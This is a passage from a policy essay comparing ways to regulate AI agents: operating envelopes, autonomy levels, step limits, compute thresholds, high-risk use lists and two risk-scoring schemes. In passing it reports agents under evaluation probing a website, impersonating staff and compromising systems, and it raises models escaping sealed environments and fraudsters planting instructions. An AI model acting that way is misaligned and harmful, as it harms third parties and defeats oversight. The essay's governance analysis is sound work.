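Platforms such as cloud hosts, app stores and payment networks can act faster than insurers or authorities. A payment network could block a dangerous agent in every country within minutes. But a platform that sells its own agents could use safety as an excuse to exclude competitors, so companies would need a way to appeal. A platform might also tolerate a profitable agent that harms people who aren't the platform's customers.

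Customers also have little reason to protect a stranger whose address the agent might leak. This is true both of a large bank, which can demand test results and send its own engineers to check them, and of a small shop, which will probably trust the sales brochure.

Private approval could therefore be enough for Agent C if the law set a few conditions, such as the outside test and a person who rechecks refusals. A public authority should decide whether to approve Agent B, because the people who could lose their records have no say in the terms that the company, its supplier and its insurer agree on. The authority could still accept an insurer's tests as evidence if it could read the full results and ask for more.

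## Sorting agents by autonomy, computing power or use instead

Approving an operating envelope takes a lot of work for both the company and the authority. The authority could avoid some of this work by sorting agents by a simpler measure, such as how often a person steps in, how much computing power went into the model, or what the company uses the agent for.

### Levels of autonomy

The main argument for sorting agents by autonomy is that a person who must approve a step can block it if it is bad. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role.

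| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice while the agent plans and does most of the work |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can press an emergency stop |

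("Operator" here means the person using the agent, not the company that answers for it.)

They argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from an agent's ability. In their example, the agent has the same model, tools and research question at every level. At level 1 it suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report.

They also propose "autonomy certificates". A developer would give an outside body, such as a government agency, a working copy of the agent and evidence that it never acts above a stated level. The body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, so a developer that added a database tool would have to renew it.

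To find an agent's level, testers would let it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reached the required success rate, it would be rated level 5. If not, a standby user would give more help in each round until it passed. This test partly measures competence rather than independence. A clumsy agent that never asks for help might pass only under close supervision and get a low autonomy level, even though nobody would supervise it that closely in real use.

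Sorting by autonomy also ranks the test cases badly. Agent A is at level 5 if it writes code overnight in its disposable copy with nobody watching, while Agent B is at level 4 because it asks an engineer before making risky changes to the live database. Feng and colleagues accept that level 5 may be justified in a closed environment, and that levels 4 and 5 can be similarly risky if the user simply approves what the agent proposes.

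The levels have a different problem with Agent C. They depend on the user, whom Feng and colleagues define as whoever makes the initial request. For Agent C, that is the customer. If the agent asked customers to confirm every refund, it would count as less autonomous, but this wouldn't stop a fraudster, who would confirm the refund.

Autonomy is also hard to measure consistently. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), three researchers scored ten agent applications on five attributes by reading the code, which avoids the cost and danger of running the agents. Their agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 on what actions an agent could take, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This low agreement is also a concern for envelope approval, which depends on knowing exactly what an agent can do.

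### A limit on unsupervised steps

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes counting the actions an agent takes before a person gets involved. He wants to prevent human extinction and other irreversible global catastrophes. Nobody can list everything that might cause such a catastrophe or observe the whole state of the world, but an agent's actions are easy to record. Longer sequences of actions also make more outcomes possible, including dangerous ones.

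He calls a sequence "acceptable" if its risk of catastrophe is low, and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. His simplest rule is:

if all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, then all sequences of T actions are acceptable

An agent could then take T steps without supervision. If sequences of that length also proved strongly acceptable over a period of use, the limit could rise to T + 1.

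The rule assumes that no single action taken from a safe state can cause a catastrophe, and that the first T − 1 actions leave the world in a safe state. The second assumption is the weak one, as Agent B's leak through the bug tracker shows on a smaller scale. Reading a customer's address and posting a public reply are each harmless alone, so the rule would allow both in a row.

Osogami's formal definition excludes this case, because a sequence is strongly acceptable only if every sequence close to it is acceptable too. When "close" means one step longer, an authority can't call the T − 1 steps strongly acceptable until it knows that all the T-step sequences are acceptable. The inference is valid but nearly circular, because the rule was supposed to establish whether the T-step sequences are acceptable.

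The mathematics also assumes that the distance between two sequences limits how much their risks can differ. If that distance is the difference in length, two sequences of equal length have no distance between them and must be equally risky, so reading 100 rows would be as dangerous as deleting them. Osogami mentions finer measures of similarity, but an authority using one would need separate evidence for each kind of sequence.

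Collecting the evidence would be difficult in any case. An agent with 20 possible actions has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, five-step sequences and about 10 trillion ten-step ones, so testers could try only a sample. If they missed a dangerous sequence, the authority might not learn that the limit was too high until an accident happened. A shop can recover from an accident by issuing refunds, but if an accident caused human extinction, no one would be left to correct the limit. Osogami presents the rule as a baseline for further research and says it doesn't fully solve the problem.

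A step limit would also restrict Agent A, which may need thousands of harmless steps, while allowing a deletion as quick as the one at PocketOS. An agent with a command line could put a thousand changes into one script, which would count as a single step. But a limit is easy to add as an extra condition. For example, Agent B's company could require a check by an engineer after every 50 actions. Osogami suggests that the agent could keep its own count, but a count kept by the database would be more reliable.

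### Computing power

The EU's AI Act identifies the most capable general-purpose models partly by the computing power used to train them. The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic calculations such as additions), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A model with such capabilities counts as a systemic risk, and its developer has extra safety duties. The Commission can add models below the threshold, and developers of models above it can argue that their model's abilities don't justify the label, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

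A common estimate of training computation is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of text fragments in its training data. Osogami applies it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion values and was trained on 15 trillion fragments. The result is about 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold.

Training compute worked well as a measure while developers improved models mainly by training bigger ones on more data, and Epoch AI, a research group, calls it a useful proxy for capability. But since late 2024 developers have also released reasoning models, which do much more computing when answering. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on certain tests this improved results as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations,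 a fifth of the threshold, could match an older kind of model trained with twice the threshold.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) adds that a company can make a model more capable by running it repeatedly or by giving it tools and a lasting memory. None of this increases the total computing power used in training. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) says the effect on regulation depends on where the extra computing goes. A training threshold misses computing spent on customers' requests, but the consequences are less clear if developers spend it within a longer training programme.

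The EU's rule for modified models has a similar gap. Under an indicative test, a company that alters someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the change took more than a third of the original training computation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Retraining a model for a particular job typically takes less than 1%, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, and giving Agent B a key to the backup store requires no training.

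A regulator could also count the computing an agent does during use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training computing and computing during use. Osogami objects that it is unclear where one run ends. An agent may save its results for another agent to use later, and many copies may work on one problem at once.

### Why a computing threshold is still useful

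A regulator can apply the computing-power threshold before anyone has built the model. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they can forecast whether they will cross it. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. An operating envelope, by contrast, doesn't exist until a company decides how to use the model.

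The threshold also covers dangers that limits on deployment can't remove. Someone who steals a copy of a model won't apply for permission to use it, and neither will most people who download a model its developer has published. Harm can also occur during testing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes three incidents in October 2026 in which agents in another company's safety evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, though they accessed no private data. OpenAI's models were also being tested when they compromised systems at Hugging Face.

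These reasons support examining some models early, but not grading agents by training computation. Agents A, B and C could all run on one model and would then get the same grade. If Agent B's company switched to a small model below the threshold, its agent would no longer get the extra scrutiny, although it could delete the same tables and might be more likely to do so by mistake. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses thresholds as an "initial filter", and Ansari likewise calls them necessary but not sufficient.

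### Lists of high-risk uses

Lawmakers can instead list the uses that worry them. The EU AI Act has eight categories of high-risk use, including employment, education and law enforcement (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

A list of uses is predictable because a company can read it before building anything. It can also cover harm that occurs while the company still has control of the agent, which an envelope could miss. For example, a rule for recruitment systems can require a company to check whether its screening agent slightly favours applicants from certain postcodes.

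But Agent B could still erase the company's order history, even though its work isn't on the list. It's hard to tell what else an agent can reach from what the company uses it for.

The list is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent. An office assistant might summarise meetings on Monday and rank 40 job applicants on Tuesday because a manager pasted in their CVs. Perhaps without knowing it, the company would then take on the provider's duties, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. An approval limited to the intended use would not cover the manager's request, and approving every possible use in advance would be impractical.

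An operating envelope would help only partly. The company could block the assistant from the personnel files, but that wouldn't stop a manager from pasting in text. The company would also need a filter that recognises CVs, and the filter would sometimes be wrong.

### Two scoring schemes

Two schemes from July 2026 try to combine several of these measures. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions:

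- how it works: autonomy, scope of decisions, links between successive actions, and memory
- what it controls: authority to act, reach into other systems, and control over other agents
- what could go wrong: spread of harm, reversibility, sensitivity of data, harm from combining data, and routes by which data can leave

A single score of 3 puts an agent in tier 3, the highest, so that low scores elsewhere can't hide a serious danger. The scheme also averages the scores, but the average never changes the tier, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2, which already puts the agent in tier 2.

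The strict rule does little to distinguish between agents. Agent A would be in tier 3 because it works without supervision, Agent B because it could do irreversible damage, and Agent C because it can pay out money. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score, four are in tier 3 and none is in tier 1.

Their examples also show how much the result depends on the scorer. The rubric gives a 3 for full authority to carry out transactions, but their payment agent gets a 1 on that dimension and is placed in tier 2. A system that only advises people is in tier 3 because it may read regulated data.

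Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, use a formula designed for banks:

risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact scores range from 1 to 10 and autonomy scores from 1 to 5. Each tool adds from 0.5 points for reading internal data to 5 points for making irreversible changes, capped at 20 for all tools combined. The maximum risk score is 38. Tier 1, the highest here, starts at 28.5, and tier 2 starts at 15.2.

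Agent B might score 8 for impact, since it changes live records directly but doesn't trade or grant credit. Its autonomy score is 4, because it handles routine repairs alone and refers exceptions to an engineer. Suppose it has four tools: reading the database (0.5), reading the bug tracker (1), correcting rows without a tested backup (5) and posting public replies (5). Its risk is 0.6 × 32 + 0.4 × 11.5 = 23.8, which puts it in tier 2.

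The tier depends heavily on the autonomy score. If nobody reviewed individual actions, Agent B would score 5 for autonomy and 28.6 in total, just enough for tier 1. If each action were delayed so that an engineer could intervene, autonomy would be 2 and the total 14.2, which would put Agent B in the lowest tier. The score falls without any evidence that the engineer catches mistakes, whereas a drone operator would have to prove that a safeguard worked to get that much credit for it. If a person approves every action, an agent can't score more than 14, even with the highest impact and the most dangerous tools.

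With similar assumptions, Agent A scores 4 and Agent C about 10, so the order is the same as in the harm class.

| Method | Agent A | Agent C | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope, with the repaired table | I | II | V |
| Autonomy level | 5 | 4, if a clerk counts as the user | 4 |
| Training computation | Same model | Same model | Same model |
| EU list of high-risk uses | Not listed | Probably not listed | Probably not listed |
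| TrustX (3 is highest) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recursive Governance (1 is highest) | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Neither scheme scores an agent's contact with hostile strangers. This matters most for Agent C under Recursive Governance. Narayanan and Nagaraj require tests with planted instructions for tier 1, but only checks on the pattern of an agent's outputs for tier 3. An agent that fraudsters try to trick every day could therefore go without the test it most needs.

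Nobody has validated either scheme against real incidents. Liu and colleagues call their scores illustrative and acknowledge that different people may score the same agent differently. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 invented agents without using a language model. When they made one agent fail, their program correctly blocked the six agents that depended on it. That shows the program works as designed, but not that agents with higher scores cause more harm. The harm and exposure classes used for Agents A, B and C have not been validated either. A fair test would score several hundred agents before companies deploy them, then compare the scores with the agents' incidents a year later.

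### Approving the model, then the deployment

In ordinary aviation, authorities examine both the machine and the job. They approve an airliner's design once, and each airline then needs its own permission to operate. Drone authorities also examine both, and look more closely at the design as the SAIL rises.

An authority for agents could work in two stages as well. It would first test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and then approve an operating envelope for each deployment that needed one. If 1,000 companies rented the same model and a thorough hacking test took 500 hours, testing the model once instead of 1,000 times would save almost 500,000 hours.

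The simpler measures would be useful within this arrangement. The authority could use training computation to decide which models to test first. The envelope could include conditions on autonomy and the number of steps, as AI-GRACE already does for autonomy. A list of sensitive uses could trigger checks for unfair treatment.

The results of the first stage should also affect the second. If testers found that a model could escape from ordinary sealed environments, the authority could require a stronger seal even for Agent A. This would address much of the worry that limits that contain a weak model may not contain a strong one.

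EU law already regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But the rules for AI systems rely mainly on the list of uses, so no official would examine Agent B's access to the database.

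The comparison with aviation has limits. Engineers can analyse an aircraft's parts, so a type certificate is evidence that the aircraft is safe within stated conditions. A test of a model shows only which dangerous abilities the testers found, and more reasoning time or better tools might reveal others. The approval should therefore state how much computing the testers allowed per task. If they allowed an hour's worth, a company that wanted to give its agent ten hours' worth would need a new test.

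The authority also shouldn't copy the drone rule that bases how closely a design is checked on the operation it will be used for. A small drone over an empty field needs little checking, because it can't do much harm there. But a model that is very good at hacking may be dangerous even when deployed for a harmless purpose, since it might escape or someone might steal it. Its developer should have to submit it for testing whatever the first customer plans to do with it.

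Updates would strain both stages. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent as soon as its supplier changed the model, until the agent passed its tests again. If 1,000 companies used the same model, one update could stop all their agents at once, unless the supplier kept the old version available during the tests.

The first stage would also need more testers than the EU has. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2028. If developers offered them all in Europe and the unit didn't grow, each staff member would have to cover three to nine models. The Commission could raise the threshold so that fewer models needed a full test, or pay outside laboratories to do some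 of the testing.
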